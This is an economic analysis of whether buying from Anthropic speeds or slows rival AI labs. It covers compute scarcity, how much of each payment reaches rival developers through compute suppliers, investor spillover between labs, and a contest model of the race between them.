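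Nick Patience reports a November survey by the research firm Futurum in which 62% of companies using Claude said that limits had slowed or blocked their work in the previous 30 days, compared with 37% for ChatGPT and 32% for Gemini. These numbers probably overstate the shortage of capacity, because they include companies that reached their plan's usage allowance, and a lab with plenty of chips might still set low allowances to sell more expensive plans. Customers also dispute what the plans include, and a US judge has let some claims proceed over Anthropic's promise of "5x or 20x more usage" on its Max plans, according to *Anthropic must face Claude Max ad claims, report says* (Constantin, 2026).

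The shortage also seems to have been less severe than in spring. Anthropic cut the price of Claude Opus by 20% in September, which would be odd if it couldn't serve its existing customers. The most likely explanation is greater efficiency. Anthropic says that a task costs customers about 40% less on Opus 5.5 than on Opus 5, because of both lower prices and better efficiency, and that this hasn't reduced its margins. If each task needs fewer chips, the same data centres can serve more people.

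Anthropic's run rate also rose by $10 billion in October, to $81 billion, so it was clearly finding capacity for much more paid work. But this doesn't show what effect one more customer would have, because if Anthropic fills all the capacity it adds each month, each additional customer can still displace another. The price cut is better evidence that *x* had fallen below its spring level, though the survey makes it unlikely that *x* had reached 0.

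### What a rival does after losing a customer

The same reasoning applies to the lab that loses the sale. If OpenAI has more demand than it can serve, a departing customer frees capacity for someone else, and OpenAI's revenue may hardly fall. In spring 2026, when OpenAI and Anthropic were both short of chips, moving a subscription from ChatGPT to Claude may have mostly changed which people used which product. When OpenAI has spare capacity, nobody is waiting to take a departing customer's place, so it loses more revenue.

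OpenAI could also cut its prices to replace the lost work. If it cuts them by 10% and the elasticity of demand is 1.1, use rises by about 12% and revenue by about 1%. With an elasticity of 0.5, use rises by 5% and revenue falls by 5%, since existing customers now pay less. A price cut can therefore restore OpenAI's usage while making its loss of revenue worse. A single lab's usage should respond more strongly to a price cut than the whole market's would, because some of the lab's new customers come from rivals, including the careful lab.

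OpenAI cut prices fivefold in July, and Anthropic followed with a 20% cut in September, according to Yeni Şafak's *Anthropic IPO faces commoditization risks*. OpenAI may have been trying to win back customers it had lost to Claude. But Moonshot was undercutting both labs with open models, and the price of AI text processing had already fallen 97% since the end of 2024, according to Morningstar data cited in the article. Because prices were falling so quickly anyway, nobody can say how much of OpenAI's cut was a response to Anthropic's sales.

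### The short run and the long run

The number of chips hardly changes within a week, so the elasticity of supply over that period is close to 0. Over a year or two, labs can order more chips. Anthropic buys capacity 12 to 18 months ahead, so a sale today mostly affects its forecasts for late 2027 and beyond. The Indian Express reports that the company expected to have more than 3.5 gigawatts of computing in 2026 and aims to double that in 2027. If the long-run elasticity of supply were 10, about 90% of added demand would become added use.

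Construction delays could keep the figure lower. Tom Brown, Anthropic's chief compute officer, said in September that the industry had a "huge shortage" of power and labour. TeraWulf, which is building a data centre for Anthropic in New York state, had to compete for electricians with the builders of a football stadium. An analyst in Morningstar's *Anthropic’s IPO will be huge—and risky* distinguishes capacity under contract from capacity with power and permits. If projects run late, he says, Anthropic will have to limit usage, delay new customers or buy scarcer computing elsewhere.

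Labs compete for the same sites and chips, so some of Anthropic's new capacity might otherwise have gone to a rival. Payment records wouldn't show this diversion. The SpaceX data centre may be an example, although the deal also pays the owner of a rival lab.

New demand can lead to new data centres more easily than lost demand can cancel them. Kahn (2026) points out in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* that Anthropic largely can't back out of its compute commitments, while its customers can leave at any time. A lab with similar commitments that lost customers would still have the chips, and would probably cut prices to keep them in use. Its revenue would fall first, and its capacity would shrink only when it placed smaller orders or investors declined to fund new ones.

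The effect of a subscription therefore depends on how long someone keeps paying. A person who subscribes to Claude for one month during a shortage mainly changes who gets served that month. Someone who subscribes for several years adds to the demand that labs build for, and the simple split between diversion and expansion better describes the effect of their spending.

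## How part of the payment reaches rival labs

Anthropic gets most of its computing power from other companies, several of which train AI models that compete with Claude. Some of the money a customer pays Anthropic therefore reaches rival developers, even if the customer would never have bought anything from them.

### Where a dollar paid to Anthropic goes

Anthropic spent $9.9 billion on computing and infrastructure between July and September 2026, or 58 cents per dollar of revenue, according to The Tribune's *Anthropic revenue surges 1,127% to USD 17 billion in Q3*. About $5 billion of that went to short-term computing, which costs much more than capacity booked years ahead.

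Cloud companies that resell Claude also bill the customer and keep a fee before passing the rest to Anthropic. Amazon, Google and Microsoft brought in 48% of Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic grows more reliant on Google, Amazon, Microsoft*. Anthropic's fees to resellers and similar partners were about $2.7 billion higher than a year earlier, when they were very small. If the three cloud companies received all of that, they kept about 35 cents of each dollar their customers spent on Claude. Anthropic pays no such fee on subscriptions bought on its own website.

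The table shows Anthropic's largest computing contracts. The figures come from Tom's Hardware, except for Google's, which is the higher amount from November given in Hindustan Times' *Anthropic reports $567 million loss*.

| Supplier | Amount | Runs until | Develops competing models? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Broadcom | About $161 billion | Five-year leases | No |
| Google | About $121 billion | July 2033 | Yes |
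| SpaceX, owner of xAI | Up to $120.5 billion | 2029 | Yes |
| Amazon | At least $110 billion | April 2036 | Yes |
| Microsoft | At least $44.9 billion | May 2033 | Yes |
| Nscale | Up to $44.6 billion | 2033 | No |
| Lambda | About $41.3 billion | 2034 | No |

The four suppliers with competing models account for about $396 billion. Google may also earn something from the Broadcom leases, because they are for Google's AI chips (TPUs). Amazon and Microsoft are less clearly rivals than Google and xAI, since a buyer might not consider their models close enough to the frontier.

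SpaceX currently receives more of the money than these totals suggest. Business Today's *SpaceX’s AI business gets a major boost from Anthropic* reports that one unnamed customer supplied 34.5% of SpaceX's third-quarter revenue, and that a Bloomberg source identified the customer as Anthropic. SpaceX's revenue was $14.58 billion, so Anthropic paid it about $5 billion, which is half of Anthropic's computing bill and 30% of Anthropic's revenue. Anthropic spent the same amount on short-term computing, so SpaceX may have supplied nearly all of that computing.

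The arrangement has grown quickly. In May, Anthropic agreed to pay SpaceX $1.25 billion a month for computing, nearly $45 billion in total, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic to Pay SpaceX Nearly $45 Billion for Computing Deal* (2026). By December the payments could reach $3.1 billion a month, or 46% of Anthropic's revenue at its October run rate. Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* that Anthropic plans to replace short-term computing with cheaper capacity of its own, but expects to use more short-term computing first.

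### Profit on the computing

A supplier has to pay for chips, buildings and electricity before it has anything left for research. SpaceX's AI business made an operating profit of $431 million on revenue of $7.56 billion in the third quarter, or less than 6 cents per dollar of revenue, according to The Business Times' *SpaceX profit beats estimates on 161% revenue jump*.

The margin on the computing SpaceX rents out is probably higher, because the same business includes xAI's Grok models, the social network X and the coding tool Cursor. Khaleej Times' *SpaceX quarterly revenue jumps, beats estimates as AI business surges* (2026) reports that SpaceX makes its AI money mainly by renting out data centres, not from its own models. If Grok loses money, rent from Anthropic helps cover the loss.

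Extra profit doesn't have to lead to extra AI research. Alphabet, Google's parent company, was worth about $3.5 trillion in November and can already pay for almost any Gemini project it thinks worthwhile, so a little more profit from Anthropic probably changes very little. SpaceX has less money to spare. It spent $10 billion more cash than it took in during the third quarter, and in *SpaceX (Q3 Results)*, Hargreaves Lansdown expects it to need more cash within six months. Money from Anthropic is therefore more likely to affect what SpaceX can build, though some of it could go to rockets instead of AI.

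### Gains on shares in Anthropic

Amazon owns 14.7% of Anthropic and Google 13.7% following the stock market listing in November, according to Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic’s New IPO Filing Shows Amazon, Google Will Own Over A Quarter*. Their shares carry no votes. Amazon also holds notes that would raise its stake to 23.8% if it converted them all. Seven suppliers, including Microsoft, bought a total of $26 billion of shares alongside the listing. Google and Nvidia each bought $10 billion, according to Technopolis News' *Amazon and Google to hold nearly 30% of Anthropic after IPO* (2026).

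If Anthropic makes a profit, 28.4% of it in effect belongs to Amazon and Google. Serving customers cost Anthropic about 15 cents per dollar of revenue in the first half of the year. If it kept the other 85 cents as profit, the two companies' share would be about 24 cents. But Anthropic spends most of the 85 cents on research, staff and fees, and it made an operating loss in the third quarter. Money it pays for computing can't also count as profit for shareholders.

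Amazon's and Google's shares in Anthropic can also rise in value by more than the customer pays. At about $99 a share, the price on the first day of trading, their holdings were worth about $366 billion, or $4.50 for each dollar of Anthropic's October run rate. However, that price depends on investors expecting enormous growth, and someone who pays a steady $20 a month adds little to that growth. To spend the gain, Amazon or Google would have to sell shares or borrow against them.

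*Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* (Rijo, 2026) reports that Google can make $30 billion of its funding for Anthropic depend on Anthropic meeting revenue targets. A sale that helps Anthropic reach a target could therefore bring it more of Google's money, although Google would get an investment in return and Anthropic might spend much of the cash on Google's chips.

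### Demand that helps a supplier build

A large customer can help a supplier build data centres that the supplier later uses for its own models, even if the supplier makes little profit on the sale. SpaceX put $16.4 billion into its AI business in the third quarter, according to EconoTimes' *SpaceX AI Segment Posts $7.56 Billion in Revenue, $16.44 Billion in Capex* (2026). That is more than three times what Anthropic paid SpaceX. The company's computing capacity reached 1.7 gigawatts in September, up from 0.6 a year earlier (Gulf News' *SpaceX revenue soars 161% in Q3*), and it hopes to add 10 gigawatts in 2027.

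At the full rate, Anthropic would pay SpaceX about $37 billion a year. Hargreaves Lansdown estimates that a gigawatt of capacity costs $30 billion to $50 billion, so a year of Anthropic's payments would roughly cover one gigawatt, before subtracting SpaceX's running costs. Either company can end the contract on 90 days' notice once its initial periods finish in January and March 2027. If Anthropic leaves, SpaceX keeps the chips and can use them to train Grok.

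It's hard to say how much of this construction depends on Anthropic. SpaceX might have built just as much for Google, which also rents from it, or for Grok alone. If so, Anthropic is helping to pay for data centres but not causing SpaceX to build more of them. Google and Amazon have many other cloud customers, so their plans probably depend less on Anthropic than SpaceX's do.

### How much of a dollar becomes a rival's profit

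A rough estimate for someone who buys directly from Anthropic starts with the 58 cents the company spent on computing in the third quarter, about 30 cents of which went to SpaceX. The estimate assumes that Google, Amazon and Microsoft received between half and all of the other 28 cents, and that each supplier keeps 10% to 40% of what it receives as profit. The profit percentages are guesses, since the suppliers don't publish their margins on Anthropic's contracts.

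| Per dollar of Anthropic's revenue | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paid to SpaceX | 30 cents | 30 cents | 30 cents |
| Paid to Google, Amazon and Microsoft | 14 cents | 21 cents | 28 cents |
| Supplier's profit margin | 10% | 25% | 40% |
| Profit at rival developers | 4 cents | 13 cents | 23 cents |

If the suppliers spent a quarter of that profit on developing their own models, between 1 and 6 cents would reach rival research. The estimate leaves out share gains and any effect on how much suppliers build.

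Buying through a cloud company could easily matter more than any of these assumptions. If between half and nine-tenths of the 35-cent fee is profit, the cloud company gains another 18 to 32 cents. A firm that wants less of its money to reach Google or Amazon could avoid the fee by buying directly from Anthropic.

The table describes an average dollar, but an extra dollar may have a different effect. Anthropic must pay Google and Amazon minimum amounts no matter how much computing it uses, so one more subscription doesn't change what it owes them this year. If it has spare capacity, the extra profit for suppliers could be close to zero. If it spends the whole dollar on more short-term computing from SpaceX, SpaceX's profit could be 40 cents at the highest margin in the table. Over several years the average is a better guide, because today's sales influence how much computing Anthropic orders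 later.

### The same dollar paid to OpenAI

For a buyer choosing between Anthropic and OpenAI, the difference in how much of their spending reaches rival labs matters, because OpenAI also pays other companies for computing. OpenAI has filed confidentially for a stock market listing, so outsiders can't yet follow its money in as much detail as Anthropic's. KSL's *Anthropic's $518 billion AI buildout* lists OpenAI's partners in Stargate, a $500 billion data centre plan, as SoftBank, Oracle and the investment firm MGX. None of them is a frontier lab, which suggests that less of OpenAI's computing money may reach rival developers than Anthropic's does.

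If OpenAI also spends 58 cents of each dollar on computing, a quarter to three-quarters of that spending goes to rival developers, and they keep 25% of what they receive as profit, they would earn 4 to 11 cents from each dollar paid to OpenAI. The middle estimate for Anthropic is 13 cents. Moving a dollar from OpenAI to Anthropic would therefore add 2 to 9 cents to the profits of other developers, mainly Google and SpaceX. A dollar paid to Anthropic that would otherwise have gone to no lab would add the full 13 cents. Payments to suppliers therefore matter more when a purchase enlarges the market than when it takes a sale from OpenAI.

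Very little of this money reaches OpenAI. Microsoft owns part of OpenAI, which gives it a claim on OpenAI's profits but gives OpenAI no claim on Microsoft's. For a buyer who mainly wants to avoid funding OpenAI, Anthropic's payments to suppliers barely weaken the case for choosing Claude. They weaken it much more for a buyer who considers xAI the least careful lab, because SpaceX is currently Anthropic's largest known supplier.

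### Whether Anthropic takes chips from its rivals

Anthropic's purchases could also slow rivals down by using chips and power they would otherwise have had. The company has warned that the chipmaker TSMC can't always meet demand.

In the earlier example, only 31% of added demand for AI became added use. If the same were true of chips, the other 69% of Anthropic's extra computing would be taken from other users. Many of those would be ordinary businesses or smaller AI companies. If half of that 69% came from rival frontier labs, they would lose about a third as much computing as Anthropic gained. That fraction would fall as suppliers built more capacity.

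SpaceX is the clearest possible example, since it is renting Anthropic a data centre built for xAI. Google may be another. It supplies Anthropic with TPUs while reportedly paying SpaceX around $920 million a month for computing, so it may be short of chips that it could have kept for Gemini. But it may also be renting the SpaceX capacity to serve other cloud customers. And both companies chose to supply Anthropic when they could have kept the chips, presumably because they expected the money to be worth more to them than the extra computing.

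Records of how SpaceX and Google divide their chips would help show whether Anthropic was holding its rivals back. It was if Grok or Gemini training runs were smaller or later because Anthropic had the capacity. Failed bids by rivals for the same sites and chips would also be evidence. Higher rental prices alone would not be, since growing demand across the industry could also cause them.

If Anthropic leaves SpaceX's data centres in 2027, what SpaceX does next will help show how renting to Anthropic had affected SpaceX and xAI. If SpaceX used the chips to train larger Grok models, that would suggest Anthropic had been keeping them from xAI. If it cut back construction, that would suggest Anthropic's demand had been helping it expand. If it found another tenant straight away, that would suggest Anthropic had made little difference to xAI's supply of chips or SpaceX's expansion.

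## How one lab's sales change what investors expect of the others

Anthropic's sales may make investors more optimistic about AI in general. Through this investor spillover, OpenAI can benefit from someone's Claude subscription without receiving any of the money.

### From a subscription to a training run

A lab annualizes its recent sales to get a run rate, which it gives to investors or which leaks to the press. Investors use that figure to revise their forecasts of total spending on frontier AI and of the lab's share of it. If they expect a bigger market, they will pay more for any frontier lab, whereas if they expect one lab to have a bigger share, they expect the others to have a smaller one. A lab whose valuation rises can sell the same fraction of its shares for more money and spend it on chips and larger training runs.

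These forecasts matter because investors are mostly paying for growth. OpenAI expects revenue of $35 billion in 2026 and $105 billion in 2027, according to TechCentral.ie's *OpenAI lowers funding target to $20 billion amid doubts over valuation*. Its latest valuation of $1.25 trillion is 36 times the 2026 forecast but only 12 times the 2027 forecast. An investor who stopped believing the 2027 forecast would pay much less, even if OpenAI kept all its current customers.

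A participant in the 2024 discussion about cancelling ChatGPT applied this reasoning to individual subscribers. They argued that the risk of never recovering training costs holds AI companies back, and that investors would lose interest if everyone used the free version. On this view, a subscriber's $20 matters less as revenue than as evidence that AI can earn money, and each subscriber supplies an equal share of that evidence.

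The commenter was talking about paying OpenAI, but someone who starts paying for Claude also shows that people will pay for an AI assistant. Switching a subscription from ChatGPT to Claude shows only which assistant the customer prefers, so it tells investors nothing about total demand. An investor who sees Anthropic's accounts but not OpenAI's could mistake the switch for market growth. This could easily happen because Anthropic has published detailed accounts and OpenAI hasn't.

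A higher valuation changes a lab's plans more if the lab is short of money. Anthropic had $131.8 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of September, before it sold shares to the public, according to The Tech Portal. OpenAI raised $122 billion in March but made an operating loss of about $13.5 billion in the third quarter. The $20 billion it has been trying to raise since would cover about four and a half months of losses at that rate. A higher valuation could therefore affect OpenAI's training plans more than Anthropic's.

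### When a rival gains despite losing share

A rival's expected revenue is its expected share of the market, *s*, times the expected size of the market, *M*. If its share falls to *s*′ and the market grows to *M*′, it is better off when

*M*′ ÷ *M* > *s* ÷ *s*′

If a rival's share falls from 40% to 37%, the rival is no worse off once investors expect the market to be about 8% larger (40 ÷ 37 ≈ 1.081). A small lab that loses the same three points, going from 10% to 7%, needs a market about 43% larger.

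The table shows what happens when investors raise their forecast for the market from $100 billion to $110 billion and expect the safety-focused lab to take three percentage points of market share from its main rival.

| | Share before | Revenue before | Share after | Revenue after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Careful lab | 40% | $40 billion | 43% | $47.3 billion |
| Main rival | 40% | $40 billion | 37% | $40.7 billion |
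| Other labs | 20% | $20 billion | 20% | $22 billion |
| Total | 100% | $100 billion | 100% | $110 billion |

Investors have raised their revenue forecasts by $10 billion for the whole market and $7.3 billion for the careful lab, which leaves a $2.7 billion increase for its competitors. Let *m* be the number of dollars investors add to their market forecast for every dollar they add to the careful lab's. Competitors' expected revenue then changes by *m* − 1 dollars for each dollar added to the lab's forecast. In the table, *m* is about 1.37, so competitors' expected revenue rises by about 37 cents per dollar.

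If investors knew where every sale came from and drew no wider conclusions from it, *m* would be 1 − *D*, where *D* is the diversion ratio, and competitors would lose *D*, as in the buyer's own accounts. Investor spillover raises *m* above that level, but competitors gain only if *m* exceeds 1.

Investors ultimately care about profit, and competition that shifts market share can also lower prices. If the main rival's profit margin fell from 20% to 15%, its profit would drop from $8 billion to $6.1 billion even though its revenue had risen. Fund manager Dan Niles blames a price war between Anthropic and OpenAI for part of the fall in AI shares, in a CNBC article republished by Ya Libnan as *Anthropic was supposed to save the AI trade. What went wrong?* (2026).

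### How competitors' shares react to each other's news

Finance researchers have found that news about one company can raise or lower its competitors' share prices. In *Contagion and Competitive Intra-Industry Effects of Bankruptcy Announcements*, Lang and Stulz (1992) studied how competitors' shares moved when a company announced its bankruptcy. The news could hurt competitors by suggesting that the whole industry was in trouble, which is called *contagion*, or help them by leaving them more customers. On average, competitors' shares fell by 1%. They fell further in industries where companies had a lot of debt, and in industries where competitors' shares usually moved with the bankrupt company's. They rose in industries where a few companies dominated and companies had little debt.

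Good news about earnings can spread in the same way. *Intra-Industry Information Transfers Associated with Earnings Releases* (Foster, 1981) found that when a company's earnings moved its share price, competitors' shares tended to move in the same direction. Stock market listings seem to have the opposite effect. *The New Game in Town* (Hsu, Reed and Rocholl, 2010) found that companies' shares fell when a competitor completed a listing and rose when a competitor withdrew one. Companies also performed worse after a competitor listed, perhaps because the competitor had more money to spend. Anthropic's sales could therefore help OpenAI raise money, while Anthropic's listing could make it harder.

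The conditions that Lang and Stulz identified don't give a clear prediction for AI. A few labs dominate the market, which favours the competitive effect. But the labs also sell similar products to many of the same customers and have huge computing commitments that work rather like debt, and both of these favour contagion. The effect probably also depends on what investors are most unsure about. Strong sales at one lab are good news for all of them if investors doubt that customers will pay enough for AI, but bad news for the others if investors are confident about total demand and only wonder which lab will win.

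### Valuations and revenue in 2026

Many of the published revenue run rates are unreliable. In March, OpenAI said it was on pace for $25 billion of revenue a year, compared with $19 billion for Anthropic, according to Axios. By October, one person familiar with OpenAI's pitch to investors put its run rate at $50 billion, according to a Reuters report in The Straits Times (*OpenAI seeks to accelerate fundraising ahead of Anthropic IPO, sources say*). *OpenAI Is Hitting Serious Financial Trouble* (Landymore, 2026) reports that the $50 billion figure was nearly $20 billion less than OpenAI had told investors a month earlier.

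Quarterly revenue is a better guide. OpenAI's was about $10 billion in the third quarter, up about 50% from the second, according to Interfax-Ukraine's *OpenAI провела інвестраунд на $15 млрд, отримавши оцінку в $1,25 трлн*. Anthropic's was $16.96 billion, according to its filing. The two figures aren't directly comparable, because OpenAI subtracts its partners' share of sales and Anthropic counts everything customers pay through cloud companies. If those companies still bring in 48% of Anthropic's revenue and keep about 35 cents of each dollar, Anthropic's figure would be about $14 billion by OpenAI's method, still well above OpenAI's.

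| 2026 | Lab | Event | Valuation | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| March | OpenAI | Raised $122 billion | $852 billion | Completed |
| May | Anthropic | Raised $65 billion | $965 billion | Completed |
| Late September | OpenAI | Sought $30 billion | $1.4 trillion | Unnamed sources |
| Early October | Anthropic | Discussed a listing | Up to $2 trillion | Press reports |
| 6 November | OpenAI | Received the first $11 billion of up to $20 billion | $1.25 trillion | Unnamed sources |
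| 18 November | Anthropic | Sold $81.3 billion of shares to the public | About $1.5 trillion | Public price |

The figures for OpenAI come from Nairametrics' *OpenAI secures $11 billion in fresh funding at $1.25 trillion valuation* (2026), and the May figure for Anthropic comes from The Paypers' *OpenAI reportedly in talks for USD 30 bln raise ahead of IPO* (2026).

Anthropic's and OpenAI's valuations each rose by roughly half between the spring and November. Over the same months, Anthropic went from earning less than OpenAI to earning much more. If investors had seen Anthropic's growth only as business lost by OpenAI, OpenAI's valuation should have fallen. But OpenAI's own revenue was growing fast enough to explain its higher valuation without any spillover from Anthropic's growth.

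The autumn looks like a better test, because Anthropic had bad news of its own. Its third-quarter results fell short of expectations, and some investors argued for a valuation of $1.5 trillion instead of $2 trillion. Over the following weeks, OpenAI cut its asking valuation from $1.4 trillion to $1.25 trillion. At first glance, weak sales at one lab lowered both valuations, which suggests that strong sales would have raised both.

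However, investors' valuation of OpenAI may hardly have changed. In mid-September, their offers valued it at only $1.2 trillion, while it thought it was worth $1.5 trillion, according to Dina's *OpenAI eyes a private round at a $1.5tn valuation* (2026). The later cut could mean that OpenAI accepted an offer close to the one it already had. Investors were also turning against AI companies in general. Nvidia's shares fell 47.5% between 6 October and 20 November, according to Bomey's *Nvidia shares plunge as Anthropic can't stop the AI selloff* (2026). CNA's *AI stock rout deepens, with Anthropic hitting $74* (2026) suggests several causes for the fall in AI shares, including the US midterm elections, proposed tariffs, inflation and the amount of debt funding new data centres.

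Share prices during Anthropic's first week of trading are even harder to interpret. On 19 November, Anthropic's shares rose 17% above their offer price, while the Nasdaq fell 2.25% and Alphabet and Amazon also closed lower. The next day, Anthropic fell 8.5% and Nvidia 14%, according to Mint's *Nvidia vs Anthropic shares* (2026). On 25 November, Anthropic dropped as low as $73.85 in the morning but, according to Deutscher's *AI infrastructure stocks continue their slide, but Anthropic closes higher* (2026), ended the day up. Anthropic had published its third-quarter revenue on 2 November, so none of these moves was a reaction to new sales figures. Alphabet and Amazon are also poor stand-ins for a rival lab, since they own large stakes in Anthropic.

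### Whether Anthropic's success made it harder to fund OpenAI

Landymore reports that an investor in both companies told the Financial Times, "The biggest loser from Anthropic's IPO is OpenAI." By early December, OpenAI was still struggling to complete its $20 billion funding round.

One possible reason is that Anthropic took money that OpenAI might have received. The two labs increasingly approach the same investors, some of whom told Reuters that they saw OpenAI's hurry in October as an attempt to secure money that would otherwise have gone to Anthropic's listing. Anthropic's share sales came to $119.5 billion, including sales by its co-founders, according to Business Today's *Anthropic shares plunge after record IPO*. OpenAI has been seeking $10 billion to $15 billion less than it first wanted. Even if that whole shortfall went to Anthropic instead, it would account for only about 8% to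 13% of Anthropic's share sales.

Anthropic's accounts also let investors compare it with OpenAI. Anthropic's operating loss in the third quarter was $567 million, while OpenAI's was $13.5 billion. One person told Reuters that OpenAI wanted to finish its fundraising before investors could make that comparison, so OpenAI apparently expected to look worse.

An investor who prefers Anthropic may still pay more for OpenAI when Anthropic does well. One such investor, who owns shares in both companies, said their valuations shouldn't be within 20% of each other, according to Οικονομικός Ταχυδρόμος's *OpenAI* (2026). Anthropic was trading at about $1.4 trillion, so a 20% discount would have put OpenAI at $1.12 trillion, below the $1.25 trillion it was asking for. If Anthropic rose to $2 trillion, the same discount would put OpenAI at $1.6 trillion. Under this rule, Anthropic's success lowers OpenAI's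 price only if it makes investors widen the discount enough to outweigh Anthropic's rise.

Nearly all of this evidence comes from unnamed people, some of whom may have had reason to talk down OpenAI's price while they decided whether to invest. It is reasonable evidence that Anthropic's listing and its much smaller losses hurt OpenAI's fundraising. It is much weaker evidence about the effect of Anthropic's sales, which could have helped OpenAI at the same time.

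### Whether anyone has funded one AI company because of another's sales

The clearest example involves computing suppliers rather than a rival lab. Asianet Newsable's *CRWV, IREN, NBIS Stocks Extend Neocloud Selloff As Anthropic IPO Rally Fades* reports that figures in Anthropic's prospectus made the hedge fund manager Eric Jackson more optimistic about companies that rent out AI computing. He cited how much more existing customers were spending and the growing number that spent over $100,000 a year. He thought the best-funded suppliers could become much larger than investors expected. Most investors evidently disagreed, since shares in three of these suppliers, CoreWeave, Nebius and Iren, fell 12% to 24% that week.

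Amazon's investment in OpenAI may be another example. Amazon had backed Anthropic for years and resold Claude, so it knew better than most investors how much companies would pay for AI. In February 2026 it committed up to $50 billion to OpenAI. Claude's sales may have convinced Amazon that a second lab was worth funding, but it could equally have invested to gain OpenAI as a cloud customer or to own a stake in whichever lab won.

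Some observers discuss Anthropic's and OpenAI's success together. In May, Willison argued that businesses' willingness to pay full API prices for coding tools showed that both labs had found products the market wanted. But he had evidence from each lab, including OpenAI's own price rises, so he wasn't relying on Anthropic's sales to judge OpenAI.

Spillover could also reach rivals through the large cloud companies' spending on data centres. According to the CNBC article, many investors and analysts thought Anthropic's successful listing was a good sign for capital spending across the technology industry. Nvidia, which sells chips to all the large cloud companies, reported quarterly revenue of $115.8 billion two days before Anthropic's debut and forecast $130 billion for the next quarter. But customers had planned those purchases long before the listing, and borrowing for new ones was becoming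 more expensive. By 25 November, the cost of insuring against a default by Oracle or Alphabet had reached a record.

### How much one purchase can tell investors

Investors change their forecasts only when sales surprise them. In a standard statistical model of learning, they raise their forecast of the market by

*K* × surprise, where *K* = *U*² ÷ (*U*² + *E*²)

*U* measures how unsure investors are about the size of the market, and *E* measures how far off an estimate based on one lab's results could be. Both are standard deviations. Suppose Anthropic's results suggest a market $12.5 billion larger than the $100 billion investors had forecast. If *U* is $20 billion and *E* is $10 billion, *K* is 0.8, so investors raise their forecast by 0.8 × $12.5 billion, or $10 billion. The main rival in the earlier table then gains $0.7 billion, even though it loses three percentage points of market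 share.

Once investors know the market better, *U* might be only $5 billion. *K* is then 0.2, and the same surprise raises the forecast by only $2.5 billion. The rival now expects 37% of $102.5 billion, or $37.9 billion, which is $2.1 billion less than before. So the same results can help a rival while investors are unsure whether AI will make money, but hurt it later. The 2024 argument about subscriptions was probably more accurate at the time than it is now that investors have seen labs earn tens of billions of dollars and are asking about profits instead.

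One subscription also has a small effect on investors in dollar terms. OpenAI's valuation is about 25 times its $50 billion run rate, so a $240-a-year subscription corresponds to $6,000 of valuation. A lab that sells about 1.6% of its shares, as OpenAI would by raising $20 billion, would receive $96 of that $6,000.

Even an estimate of $96 is too high for a typical subscriber, because a multiple of 25 assumes rapid growth and most people keep paying the same $20 a month. If the lab keeps 40% of the fee as profit and investors want a 10% annual return, the subscription is worth at most $960 to them, even if it lasts forever. The lab would then raise about $15 more, rather than $96.

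Those figures are for the lab that sells the subscription. If a Claude subscription also increased rivals' expected revenue by 37 cents per dollar, as in the earlier table, OpenAI would raise between $6 and $36 more in a funding round of that size. If investors saw the subscription mainly as a sign that Anthropic was winning, OpenAI would raise less than it would have without the subscription. Either way, the effect is much smaller than the $240 a year that OpenAI loses when someone switches to Claude.

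A large contract can influence investors more than its share of revenue would suggest. Anthropic's prospectus counts the customers that paid it at least $100,000, $1 million or $10 million over the previous year, and about 250 paid at least $10 million, according to Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic IPO Filing Shows Customers Paying Over $1M A Year* (2026). One more $10 million customer would raise that count by 0.4% but revenue by only about 0.015% at the third-quarter rate. Investors like Jackson cite these counts to explain why they expect demand to grow.

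A well-known customer can matter even more, because investors may expect similar companies to follow it. Willison describes how Uber overspent on AI tools early on, and one executive later questioned what the company was getting for the money. The story was widely repeated as evidence that AI was failing to pay off. He thought people had read far too much into it. A well-known company that praised Claude could be just as influential in the other direction, whatever it spent.

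A customer's public statements affect which forecast investors change. A firm that announces large savings from using Claude encourages investors to expect a bigger market, which helps every lab. A firm that says it replaced OpenAI with Anthropic because it trusts Anthropic more mainly tells them about market share. A buyer that doesn't want to attract more investment to the whole industry could therefore refuse to appear in Anthropic's marketing, or agree only if it can say which lab it left and why.

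## Whether lost sales slow a rival or make it race harder

A rival that loses customers has less money for chips and research, but it also has a new reason to spend what it has left on catching up. So buying from a safety-focused lab doesn't necessarily reduce the risk OpenAI creates, even when all of the money would otherwise have gone to OpenAI.

### What a lab can build after losing customers

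In the short run, losing customers can leave a lab with more computing for research, because the same chips can run research or serve customers. According to *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (2026), research and development took about three-quarters of OpenAI's computing spending in 2024 and about half in 2025. Suppose a lab splits its chips equally between research and customers, then loses a tenth of its customers' work. If no other customers are waiting for that capacity, the lab can give research 10% more computing the same day. The lost revenue matters later, when the lab orders its next chips or asks investors for more money.

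How much lost sales matter to a rival lab depends on whether money is what limits it. A fall in revenue would probably affect OpenAI sooner than Google, because OpenAI depends on investors to cover its losses.

### A contest between two labs

Economists often study races with a model from Gordon Tullock, in which players spend money to improve their chance of winning a prize. Suppose the careful lab values winning at *V*₁ and its rival values it at *V*₂. They spend *e*₁ and *e*₂ on the race, and each lab's chance of winning is its share of the total. The careful lab chooses *e*₁ to maximize

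*V*₁ × *e*₁ ÷ (*e*₁ + *e*₂) − *e*₁

An extra dollar of effort raises its chance of winning by *e*₂ ÷ (*e*₁ + *e*₂)², so it stops spending when *V*₁ times that figure equals 1. The rival does the same calculation with *V*₂. Solving the two conditions together gives

*e*₁ = *V*₁²*V*₂ ÷ (*V*₁ + *V*₂)²

with the same formula for the rival after swapping *V*₁ and *V*₂. Total effort is *V*₁*V*₂ ÷ (*V*₁ + *V*₂).

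| Situation | *V*₁, *V*₂ | Careful lab's effort | Rival's effort | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labs are level | 1, 1 | 0.250 | 0.250 | 0.500 |
| Value shifts to the careful lab | 1.5, 0.5 | 0.281 | 0.094 | 0.375 |
| Both values grow | 1.5, 1.5 | 0.375 | 0.375 | 0.750 |
| Only the careful lab's value grows | 1.5, 1 | 0.360 | 0.240 | 0.600 |
| Careful lab is behind | 0.5, 1.5 | 0.094 | 0.281 | 0.375 |
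| Careful lab is far behind | 0.2, 1.8 | 0.018 | 0.162 | 0.180 |

When the two labs start level, shifting value from the rival to the careful lab slows the race. The rival has less to win and cuts its effort by more than half, while the careful lab needs only slightly more effort against a weaker opponent. Market growth speeds up the race because both labs have more to win, and neither can ease off while the other is spending more.

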